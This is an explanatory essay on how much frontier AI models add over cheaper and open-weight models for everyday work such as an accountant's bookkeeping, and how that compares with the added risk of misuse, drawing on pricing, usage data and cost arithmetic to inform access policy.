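# How much the newest AI models add to everyday work, and how much to the risk of misuse

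## Marginal utility, marginal risk and the tiers of access to AI models

AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, vary in capability and price, and their developers release more capable ones every few months. Suppose an accountant with a small practice uses one of the cheapest models to answer client emails, total invoices and tag receipts. In November 2026, the American developer Anthropic starts selling a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and she has to decide whether it would improve her work enough to justify the price. Anthropic and any government that regulates it must also decide who should have access, because a model that is better at bookkeeping may also be better at breaking into computers or explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. If users like the accountant would gain little from the newest models, keeping those models from the general public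 might prevent serious harm without much loss to those users.

Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), published on 9 November, prices the small model Muse Ember at $0.10 and $0.50. Claude Fable 5.2's output therefore costs 80 times as much as Muse Ember's. According to *You Probably Don't Need the Newest AI Model* (Alamo, 2026), a practical guide for small businesses, most of what these firms ask of AI needs only a model nearer the cheaper end of that range. This is one practitioner's judgement, but the guide also proposes a test the accountant could run herself, which is to give both models one hard job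 from last month, such as a messy reconciliation, and see which gets it right.

### Two margins and their baselines

That test measures marginal utility, the extra benefit a user gets from a frontier model over the best model they could otherwise use. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. A widely available model is one that anyone can use free or cheaply at that date. Older and smaller models usually qualify.

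A product can have a high total value and a low marginal one. Suppose the accountant's routine paperwork takes 40 hours a month without AI, 15 hours with the cheap model and 14 with the newest, and that her time is worth $60 an hour. The newest model saves her 26 hours, worth $1,560, compared with no AI, but only one hour, worth $60, compared with the cheap model. If the month's work comes to five million tokens in and one million out, the newest model, Fable 5.2, costs $80 and the cheap one, Muse Ember, costs $1. Switching from the cheap model to the newest would save her $60 worth of time and cost her an extra $79, even though the newest model would be a bargain for an accountant who had no AI.

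The result depends heavily on the mix of jobs. If the mix also includes one tangled reconciliation that the newest model gets right and the cheap model gets wrong, and the accountant would need five hours to find and repair the error, the marginal utility rises from $60 to $360. Alamo therefore advises firms to write next to each job what a wrong answer would cost and who would catch it. For example, a clumsy subject line costs nothing, while a wrong figure in a quote can lose the contract.

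The example gives $1,560 or $60 depending on the baseline, the alternative against which one measures a gain or a risk. The baseline might be no AI, last year's model or the best model that anyone can download. Even a well-run study that compares workers with and without AI measures the total value, not the marginal value.

Baselines also change as existing capabilities get cheaper. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, reports that a million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 in late 2021, and that three years later models that matched its performance cost six cents. The price of the best current model did not fall in that way over the same years, and OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model came out at the same $60. Watkins, who teaches at the business school IMD, describes AI as getting cheap "with a lag". The delay that matters most for the debate over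 access is the access lag, the time between a capability first existing anywhere and ordinary users being able to use it. The accountant who declines Fable 5.2 today is in effect choosing to wait for similar ability at a lower price, and she loses the benefit during the wait.

Marginal risk, the counterpart of marginal utility, is the extra expected harm from giving people access to a model, compared with what they could do without it. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. If the release of a new model raises the chance to 1.1 per cent, the total expected harm is $110 million a year, but the marginal risk of the release is only $10 million. A model that gives dangerous instructions may add almost no risk if a textbook or an older model gives the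 same ones. Researchers try to estimate marginal risk by measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task, harmful or not. Uplift alone is not enough to determine the risk, since a large improvement matters little if nobody who wants to do harm can use it. It is also hard to decide whether marginal utility and marginal risk should be measured against the same baseline.

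### Who can use which model in late 2026

The most restricted models are those that developers use internally but have not released. They have no price, and outsiders know about them mainly from what companies and their staff choose to disclose.

The next tier is trusted access, in which a developer releases a model or capability only to vetted people or organisations. Anthropic sells its top models in pairs, with a Fable version for the public and a Mythos version for approved users. When it launched the first pair in June 2026, it planned to give more users access to Mythos 5 through a trusted access programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that anyone could buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Security teams and life scientists apply for the current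 Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes.

Anthropic offers the accountant paid general access. Any customer on a paid Claude plan can use Fable 5.2, and software developers can build on it at the token prices above. Misuse filters, which are separate programs called classifiers, check requests and answers for dangerous content and block or reroute them. In most Claude products, a flagged request triggers a fallback, meaning that it automatically goes to a less capable model. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Access therefore depends on the topic as well as the customer, and a paying user who has the newest model for tax law will get an older one for some questions about viruses.

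The accountant already uses the tier of free and cheap models, which includes Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Alamo lists at the same $0.50 for output on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Even lower prices are available, but with conditions. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a notice from a company whose software connects programs to many models, lists Meta's larger Muse Spark 1.3 at $4.25 per million output tokens on standard terms and $0.20 on a "contributor" tier. To get the contributor discount, customers must let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. An accountant who owes clients confidentiality could hardly agree to that.

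Prices per token are also a poor guide to the bill, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. On tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Muse Ember scored 35.8 at about $0.14 per task and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36.2 at about $0.41, by Meta's account, although the two have the same basic list price. The gap grows with agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools instead of giving one answer. The research firm Gartner, cited by Watkins, estimates that such work uses five to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot exchange. The accountant's actual cost difference between Fable and Ember could therefore be larger or smaller than 80-fold.

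Open-weight models form the last tier. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download the model for free and run it outside the developer's control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these from fully open-source models, which also include the training data and code. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from access to it, which also depends on hardware, technical ease and fitness for the user's purpose. Its example from early 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, needed at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total. Most people who use a large open-weight model therefore rent it from a company that hosts it. A well-funded criminal group could still buy the hardware and run the model itself, and no developer could then see its requests or cut it off.

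### How far open-weight models trail the best public ones

Open-weight models set the baseline for both marginal utility and marginal risk, since nobody can withdraw them once they are released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how far they were behind the frontier on 3 December. It used an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score and went back to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten it. The lag is the number of days in between.

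The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model had been released since. Launch-day figures therefore show open-weight models at their closest to the frontier. Several leading open-weight releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch, with lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

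New public models arrive in jumps, so a modest difference in score can change the measured delay by months. Ergo is 14 points below Kimi on the index and 84 days further behind. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the delay since the capability first existed longer than three months.

Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and a capability gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of task, in human working time, that open and closed models complete half the time. On Mozilla's figures, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means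 they can take on tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is no more favourable to open models than Raschka's.

The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is probably because developers can tune a model to public tests, or accidentally train on leaked questions. If so, an index built largely on public tests makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they would be on unfamiliar work. Comparisons across years are also less reliable because tests that were hard in 2023 no longer separate good models from better ones. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, therefore divides the period since 2022 into eras and judges each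 era's models by the benchmarks of that era.

Open-weight models were probably three to five months behind on general indexes in late 2026, and perhaps twice that on unfamiliar work. The lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, can differ from the general one. If this pace holds, keeping a new model from the public would withhold its general abilities for some months, until a model of similar strength was free to download.

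### How many people use which tier

No census of AI users by tier exists. The most widely quoted numbers are a rough guess that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted on the social network X in October 2026. As InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) reports it, the estimate runs as follows:

| Group | Karpathy's estimate |
|---|---|
| People who have hardly used a language model | about 6 billion |
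| Occasional users of free chatbots | 1 to 2 billion |
| Professionals who use the newest public models for programming, mathematics and other technical work | about 20 million |
| People with access to the strongest internal models | about 5,000 |

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) compares Karpathy's estimate of occasional users with a Microsoft report, which found that 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. A little over five billion people are in that age group, so the share is about one billion, the lower end of Karpathy's range. No comparable evidence supports his figures of 20 million and 5,000. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, so he has a closer view of the smallest group than most people, but his employer also has an interest in how the public sees it.

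The groups are defined partly by which models people can use and partly by what they do with them, so a subscriber who pays for Fable 5.2 and has it polish emails belongs to the third group by access but the second by use. Still, if the guess is right to within a factor of a few, one or two in every hundred AI users use the newest public models for hard technical work. A restriction would affect them first. How much everyone else would lose depends on how much the accountant and people like her would have gained from the newest model, and on how much the work of those 20 million people benefits others.

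### Two claims that people run together

The claim that cheaper models are good enough is about marginal utility, and means that the newest model adds little for most tasks of most users. Whether to restrict the newest models is a policy question, and the case for doing so requires some view of the marginal risk and some reason to think that a restriction would work.

Many people think the newest models add little to most everyday work without also thinking that access to them should be limited. Watkins expects the free tier to be the right choice for most business applications and advises firms to pay for the frontier in a small number of cases. His argument is entirely about money, and he doesn't call for limits on anyone's access. Anthropic recommends that customers start with another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and knowledge work, but it sells Fable 5.2 to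 anyone who pays. (Opus 5.5 is also close to the frontier, so this advice is little evidence that a 50-cent model would be good enough.) These positions are consistent because a product that adds little for most buyers can add a great deal for a few, and buyers can work out for themselves which group they are in.

The second claim can also stand without the first. Someone may think that the newest models would save the accountant ten hours a month and speed up medical research, and still want to limit them to vetted users because one engineered epidemic would outweigh these benefits. Societies treat some strong medicines this way. Doctors control access to them even though they work so well, and partly because they do. For a person who reasons like this, evidence that ordinary users gain a lot from the newest models shows that they would lose more under restriction, but not that restriction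 would be a mistake. If ordinary users gain almost nothing, they would lose little, but it would still be unclear whether restriction prevents any harm.

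## The case that widely available models are already enough

*What Does Agentic AI Really Cost?*, published in November 2026 by the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and the consulting firm Accenture, sets out a method for estimating what large companies would pay to run AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). By its scoring, more than 90 per cent of the tasks that agents could take over are routine enough for cheaper models, and in each of 19 industries only 6 to 11 per cent of such work typically needs a frontier model. Eric Bradlow, a vice dean at Wharton and a co-author of the paper, told Gerut for *Most work doesn't need the Ferrari of AI* (2026) that people tend to want "the shiniest object" but don't need it for most tasks.

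### How Wharton and Accenture scored the tasks

The researchers began with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026), the school's own summary, puts the starting set at more than 18,000 tasks and work activities in 923 occupations. The researchers first dropped tasks that a software agent could not do, judging by how much physical activity and human interaction each involved, which left 11,339, roughly three-fifths of the total. For an accountant, this step would probably remove counting stock at a client's warehouse but keep the reconciliation of the client's accounts.

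They then scored each remaining task on five measures of complexity:

- the number of steps that depend on one another
- whether the work must comply with laws or regulations, or stand up to an audit
- the number of computer systems involved
- whether any of the data is sensitive
- the amount of data required

A cheaper model can handle tasks with low scores, but tasks with high scores typically need a frontier model. In the life sciences, for example, enrolling people in programmes and drafting copy scored low, while developing quality-control systems for production and drafting patent applications scored high.

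The main limit of this method is that the researchers inferred which kind of model each task needs from the task's complexity. They did not compare how a cheap model and a frontier model performed on the 11,339 tasks. The five measures also reflect a company's procedures more than the difficulty of the thinking. A monthly payroll filing would score high because it involves regulation, sensitive data and several systems, but every step follows a fixed rule, so a cheap model may well get it right. Finding the one false step in a page of reasoning would score low on all five measures, but a cheap model may miss it. The scores therefore probably overstate how capable a model some tasks need and understate it for others, and finding out which error is more common would require testing real models.

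Still, the estimate has a lot of room for error. If the researchers had missed half of the tasks that need a frontier model, the true share would be 12 to 22 per cent, and nearly four-fifths of the work or more would still not need one. Accenture's own earlier figure falls in about that range. Accenture's *AI is on your P&L* (2026), published in July, estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of enterprise tasks justify "frontier or near-frontier" models, which is a wider class. (Accenture sells advice on controlling AI costs, so it has an interest in telling companies that they overspend.)

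The share of tasks that need a frontier model can also differ from their share of value. If 8 per cent of a firm's tasks need a frontier model and each is worth ten times as much as a routine task, they make up nearly half of the total value (80 of every 172 units). Bradlow gives the example of health-care research, where an AI system that helps find a promising mix of molecules could bring a company billions in revenue. His co-author James Crowley, of Accenture, said the findings are "not an argument against frontier models", which remain essential for complex, specialised and high-stakes work.

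According to Accenture's July article, a smaller model will probably do if a task breaks down into well-defined steps. The article recommends paying for a frontier model when splitting the task would destroy the insight, when the answer depends on legal, financial and regulatory judgement at once, or when errors compound over a long chain of steps. The last condition matters a great deal for agents. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, it finishes a 20-step job without error about 82 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, the figure is about 54 per cent, so a difference too small to notice in a single answer can decide whether an agent is usable.

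### Overshooting and what developers buy

Siegler (2026) argues in *The AI Overkill Era* that people and businesses are realising "they simply don't need the latest and greatest model for every task". He thinks this was always true, but that rising bills have now made people act on it. He makes exceptions for coding, agentic work and power users like himself, but doubts that most people will work that way any time soon.

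The business scholar Clayton Christensen's theory of how markets get into this position is called overshooting. The Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* sets out the steps. A market leader keeps improving its product for its most demanding customers because they are the most profitable. The product's performance outgrows what ordinary customers can use, and it becomes too complex and expensive for everyday work. Other companies offer something simpler and cheaper, which the leader dismisses as inferior. The cheaper product improves until it is good enough for most buyers, who switch because they now care more about cost, speed or independence than about further performance. If the 50-cent model already tags the accountant's receipts correctly, she is overserved in this sense, because a better model would not improve the tagging.

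If frontier models are overshooting, buyers should become unwilling to pay for the extra performance. Chris Selland, who wrote the institute's article, has looked for signs of this in data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to about 400 models from more than 80 providers. OpenRouter publishes daily token counts for each of its 50 most used models and one combined count for the rest. Since early August 2026, Selland has collected these counts, grouped them by the models' list prices and tracked each price band's share of tokens.

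Selland (2026) reports in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* that about 80 per cent of tokens went to models that charge less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3 per cent to models that charge $5 or more. When he sorted the same tokens by output price, the cheap share fell to 57 per cent and the share above $5 rose to 10.5 per cent. The second method is closer to what buyers pay for, because output tokens cost more and models that reason at length produce many of them. By either method, most tokens went to models that cost far less than Claude Fable 5.2.

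Selland found that developers used about as much of the expensive models as before, while their use of cheaper ones grew. At first he mistakenly read the data as a collapse in the top price band, because its volume had fallen by 34 per cent in five weeks while total use grew by 68 per cent. That seemed close to what Christensen's theory predicts. Then he noticed that one vendor had cut the price of a single model from $5 to $2.50, and four days later to $2. The cut moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the top band, more than the entire decline of 1.53 trillion. When he counted that model at its old price, volume in the band rose by 2 per cent.

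Selland concludes that data on consumption cannot yet settle whether the frontier is overshooting. The theory compares the capability that companies supply with the capability that a job requires, but the data show only the capability that buyers choose. Some buyers may choose too much, since "nobody gets fired for buying the expensive option". Others may choose too little and put up with the errors. Selland proposes testing the theory directly by running real business jobs, such as pulling fields from documents, on models across the full range of prices and recording, for each job, the cheapest model that meets a standard published in advance. This repeats the accountant's test from the start over many jobs and models.

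OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1 per cent. The share may be higher now, because by the company's own count its traffic grew 25-fold in the following year. The data leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, and large firms that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare prices and switch models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most users.

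Token counts also give far more weight to software than to people. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) classifies customers' access keys by how they behave. In November, keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79 per cent of tokens but only 21 per cent of requests. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so the average agentic request in October carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a human one. One program that processes the same files repeatedly overnight can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking questions. A chart of token shares therefore mostly shows which models developers pick for this kind of bulk processing, where cost matters most.

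### Satisfaction, price or habit

The share of open-weight models looks different when measured by spending. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter's, and its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports both tokens and spending. The table compares the share of open-weight models on the two services during 2026.

| Service and month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
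|---|---|---|
| Vercel, April | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| OpenRouter, November | 73 to 78% | just over 25% |

Open models' share of tokens has risen steeply, reaching 56 per cent on Vercel's gateway in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Yet in November, OpenRouter's customers spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and got only about a quarter of their tokens from them. On average, they paid eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Buyers who keep paying that much presumably think some jobs are worth it. This fits the Wharton and Accenture estimate fairly well, with cheap models handling most of the volume and expensive ones doing a smaller amount of work that buyers value more.

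The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the public frontier, so an open-weight model is not necessarily weak. Tunguz, a venture investor, classified models by capability instead. He matched OpenRouter's traffic with Artificial Analysis scores and counted a model as state of the art if it scored within 10 per cent of that week's best. From November 2025 to May 2026, about 84 per cent of the tokens went to models below that threshold. In one week of August, six models handled 80 per cent of the traffic. Their average score was 77 per cent of the frontier's, and their price was one-fortieth that of Claude Fable 5. A few points on an index can determine whether a model completes a job, so those scores do not mean the six models were 77 per cent as useful. Tunguz also says that many of the companies he invests in now default to smaller or open models. His data, he says, leave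 out traffic sent directly to the large developers.

Ramp, a company that manages business spending, has data closer to that missing part. Fortune (2026) reports that frontier models' share of AI usage among the American businesses in Ramp's data fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. The average price these businesses paid per million tokens had fallen by 41 per cent since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The good-enough view predicts the direction of this shift, but not that nearly half of the use would still be on frontier models, about three times the share that Tunguz found on OpenRouter. Part of the gap must come from different definitions of the frontier, and part probably comes from differences between the customers. Even among these businesses, the most expensive model, Claude Fable 5, had a small share. Tunguz cites Ramp figures showing that, a month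 after its launch in June, it accounted for 6 per cent of the Anthropic tokens they used and 11 per cent of what they spent with Anthropic.

A business may use a cheaper model because the results satisfy it, because the better one costs too much, or because nobody has changed the setting. Good evidence suggests that price matters. ITPro reports that Accenture told staff to stop using AI for unnecessary tasks as costs surged, and that Microsoft changed its internal guidance to cut its bill. In Ramp's data, the top 1 per cent of spenders reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. That group provides about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, so a few budget decisions can change the totals.

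A buyer who turns down a model because of its price shows only that she expects it to add less than the difference in price. The accountant who declines Fable 5.2, for instance, expects to gain less than $79 a month from it, which could mean $5 or $75. Her choice still helps the case for restriction in one respect, because she would lose nothing from a rule that kept the model from her until the price fell far enough that she would have bought it.

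The models people choose when they do not pay are a better guide to satisfaction, and here the evidence counts against the view that people are content with "good enough". Accenture reports that every new session in one of its internal systems opened with a mid-tier model, yet a large share of employees made the effort to switch to the most powerful one. The company does not give the exact share or say whether their work improved. These employees may have known from experience that the mid-tier model failed at their tasks, or they may have wanted the best model simply because it was available, as Bradlow thinks most people do.

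Habit can keep buyers using either kind of model. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June, when such models already processed 29 per cent of the gateway's tokens. A minority of customers therefore produced the whole shift. The others may have tried open models and rejected them, or may never have looked. Bradlow suspects they never looked, and told Gerut that most companies don't even think about using different models for different parts of a workflow.

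Price fits the record best of the three explanations. As their bills rose, businesses moved bulk work to cheap models but kept paying for expensive ones for other work. This supports the claim that much AI use does not need frontier models, but it is weak evidence that users would not miss them.

### An experiment in which the strongest setup came last

The case that widely available models are enough would be stronger if cheaper models matched expensive ones on real work under controlled conditions. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes a test of this by Rui Yang Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They worked with a global company that processes over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year, and built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors, resolves those it can and passes the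 rest to a person. They ran four configurations on the same 44 test invoices and measured accuracy, computation and time.

The premium configuration, which combined the strongest reasoning model available with a premium model for reading the documents, resolved 40 of the 44 invoices (91 per cent) without human help. A budget configuration resolved 42, and a mid-tier one resolved all 44. Every failure occurred in detecting duplicates, where the system had to weigh five competing rules to decide whether two invoices matched. The strongest model hedged on borderline matches that a more limited model flagged.

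To save money, another configuration kept the premium reasoning model but paired it with a cheaper document reader. It used about 68 per cent more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up badly extracted text before it could start. A cheap component can therefore raise the total cost, so using the cheapest model for each step may not save money.

The best and worst results differ by only four invoices. If each of those four failures were equally likely to fall on the premium or the mid-tier setup, all four would fall on the premium one by chance one time in 16. The test also counted an invoice as resolved only if no person had to step in, which penalised caution. A company worried about rejecting valid invoices might prefer a model that asks when it is unsure. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and that the test invoices contained clearly defined errors,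 unlike the ambiguous ones that human teams find hardest.

Those ambiguous cases matter a lot to this company. One regional division processes 97 per cent of its invoices without human intervention, but another processes only 67 per cent that way, because of problems such as inconsistent tax treatment and suppliers with several bank accounts. Teo says these problems call for judgements about context that rule-based automation has never been able to make. The experiment gives good reason to think that a mid-tier model is enough for well-defined invoice errors. It doesn't show whether a stronger model would do better on the third of the second division's invoices that still need human intervention.

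### Anthropic's advice and Raffel's argument

Anthropic's advice to start with Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work also supports the good-enough view. In the launch announcement, which Alamo quotes, the company described Fable 5.2 as best for "the most ambitious, open-ended technical work", and it recommends two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, for lighter jobs. When Opus gets something wrong, Alamo advises first raising its effort setting, which makes it work longer on the answer, and turning to Fable only if that fails.

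Anthropic advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 rather than Fable, its most expensive model. That advice deserves some weight, because a seller has an obvious reason to recommend the more expensive product. Anthropic may have other motives, though. On some subscription plans, customers can use only half of their weekly limit on Fable, which suggests that the company wants to ration it. The advice also assumes that Fable will be available when Opus fails. If a government restricted models above the level of Opus 5.5, most people who follow the advice would notice little on most days, but they would lose the second attempt on their hardest jobs.

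In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) takes the argument further and asks whether the frontier is worth pursuing at all. He compares language models with passenger aircraft. In the 1960s, after years of steady gains in speed, Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner and the 747 was a secondary one. Sixty years later most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the added cost and noise. Raffel suspects that language models could reach a similar point. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, and at some stage the improvement may no longer justify the cost.

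Raffel's main example is a bug in a web page that the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to fix. The model built its own framework for running the application and taking screenshots, and after a great deal of computation it changed two lines of styling code. Raffel thinks that a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better, and that in cases like this the extra capability mainly lets the user be lazy. This may undervalue the convenience, because somebody has to choose and set up those tools, and for a person who cannot do that, a model that needs no help may be the only one that works. A frontier model can therefore add little for a skilled programmer but a lot for a beginner with the same bug.

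The more persuasive part of Raffel's argument is that cheap models catch up over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a job that needs a frontier model today will need one-eighth of the computation in two years. Raffel cites reports that open-weight models small enough to run on a modest home computer are becoming nearly as useful for coding as the closed frontier models of late 2025. Cheap models will therefore eventually be good enough for any fixed list of jobs, and the only disadvantage of doing without frontier models is having to wait.

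The weakness in this argument is that people do not keep a fixed list of tasks. A supersonic passenger reaches the same airport a few hours earlier, but a more capable model may do work that its predecessor could not do at all, and users then start asking for it. A task from last year costs Bradlow less today, but he now asks AI to do "100 different things" that he wasn't asking for then, and his total bill has gone up.

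Raffel also cites a recent AI worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, to show how much people can get from an ordinary model with good software around it. The worm apparently runs on a somewhat mediocre local model inside a sophisticated framework. If models that anyone can download are good enough for much honest work, they may also be good enough for some attackers, and holding back the newest ones would not take those models away.

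## The case that ordinary users gain from the newest models

In *Just pick the smarter model* (2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that in almost all cases "you should just pick the smartest model you can afford". He is responding to people who say at every new release that existing models are already smart enough. Most of his examples come from programming, but his reasoning would apply to nearly any task. His three main premises are that a stronger model may need fewer tokens, that users often misjudge what their problem is, and that some solutions are beyond a weaker model however long it runs.

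Goedecke makes two exceptions, for batch data processing and for large, purely mechanical code rewrites. In both cases, someone already knows what has to happen to each record or line, and the same small step repeats so often that the price per token matters a great deal. The first exception covers the accountant's receipt tagging and much of the bulk work that developers send to cheap models through OpenRouter, so he could accept those token counts without changing his advice.

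### Price per token and price per solution

Customers want a problem solved but pay by the token, so a model with a higher price per token can still be cheaper to use if it needs far fewer tokens. Goedecke imagines a model that costs five times as much per token and solves the problem in one-tenth of the tokens, which halves the bill. At that price, the stronger model saves money only if it uses less than one-fifth of the tokens. If it uses a third of them, the bill is 67 per cent higher. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Muse Ember, so it would have to use less than one-eightieth of the tokens, which is unlikely on any job that Muse Ember can do at all. Savings are much more plausible when the two models are close in price.

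Most of an agent's bill is for reading, as Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, points out, because the model gets the whole history again at every step. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to that history. An agent that needs 20 steps reads 420,000 tokens in total, while one that needs ten reads 110,000. Halving the number of steps cuts the reading by nearly three-quarters, so a model that goes fairly directly to the answer can save more than its shorter route suggests. (Developers usually charge less for text the model has recently read, which shrinks the saving.)

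Research on coding agents partly supports this premise. A review of such studies in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, because agents reopen the same files and retry repeatedly. A model that fails less often avoids some of the most expensive runs. But the same review reports that accuracy peaks at moderate spending, and that with the same model, the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold depending on the software around it. Buyers also can't easily tell in advance how much a task will cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which Goedecke cites, found that frontier models are poor at predicting their own token use before they start a task.

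Mane's article, published the same day as Goedecke's, gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to ask which steps of a job need the strong model. *Delegent* (2026) tested a system in which a frontier model hands some steps to a small one. On coding tasks where the frontier model alone made fewer than 25 calls, spending on the frontier model fell to about 60 per cent of the original, though the arrangement cost more on 11 per cent of these tasks. On tasks with more than 200 calls, spending on the frontier model fell to about a quarter. The frontier model stays in charge throughout, so the results show that it can be made cheaper to use, but not that anyone could do without it.

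### Problems that users misjudge and problems that weaker models cannot solve

Goedecke's second premise is about problems that are larger than they look. For example, a company might notice that new customers sometimes hit a bug when they sign up. Its database may also be too small, parts of its code may work only by accident, and it may be losing sign-ups without knowing it. A model that is just smart enough will fix the bug, but a smarter one may also find these other problems.

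Similarly, suppose the accountant has a client's total that is slightly wrong, and the cheap model corrects it. A stronger model might also notice that one supplier is in the books under two names and has been paid twice. She would never have listed finding the double payment as a task, and if she compared the two models on correcting the total, she might well mark both as correct. Any list of tasks written in advance, including the one that Wharton and Accenture scored, misses this kind of help.

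Goedecke offers no measurements for this premise, only his experience that he can feel the difference between models almost minute by minute. Some problems are also as small as they look, as Simon Willison's web-page bug was. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful descriptions of some coding tasks cut token spending substantially, which gives users who know what they want another way to save money. But Goedecke argues that people often can't describe the problem because they haven't found it yet.

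*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) makes the third premise precise by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer. If a model succeeds half the time, the user needs two attempts on average. If it never succeeds, the cost is infinite, however low the price per token. Goedecke compares this with hiring and says that a small team of very good engineers finds solutions that a large group of average ones would never find.

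The comparison favors the stronger model only where the weaker one has almost no chance of success. In tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, Erol and colleagues found that lightweight models were the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic and similar problems, while reasoning models were best for hard mathematics, despite their higher prices. The small invoice experiment that the World Economic Forum described also suggests that a more capable model does not always succeed more often.

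### What checking adds to the bill

Goedecke's arithmetic leaves out the user's own time. Somebody has to read the answer and decide whether to accept it, and has to do so again after each failure. Adding this to the formula of Erol and colleagues gives:

cost per accepted result = (model cost + cost of checking) / chance of success

In an example with invented figures, a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a stronger one costs $1.00 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the person who checks the work earns $40 an hour.

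| Checking time per attempt | Cheap model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.13 | $1.05 |
| 5 minutes | $4.29 | $4.56 |
| 10 minutes | $8.46 | $8.07 |

The cheap model costs less overall when a check takes five minutes and more when it takes ten. The two cost the same at just over seven minutes, when a single check costs $4.70, far more than the 90-cent difference between the models. Human time often determines which model costs less overall, and a buyer who compares only token prices will miss this. The cheap model suits an email that takes 30 seconds to read, but probably not a reconciliation that takes 15 minutes to check.

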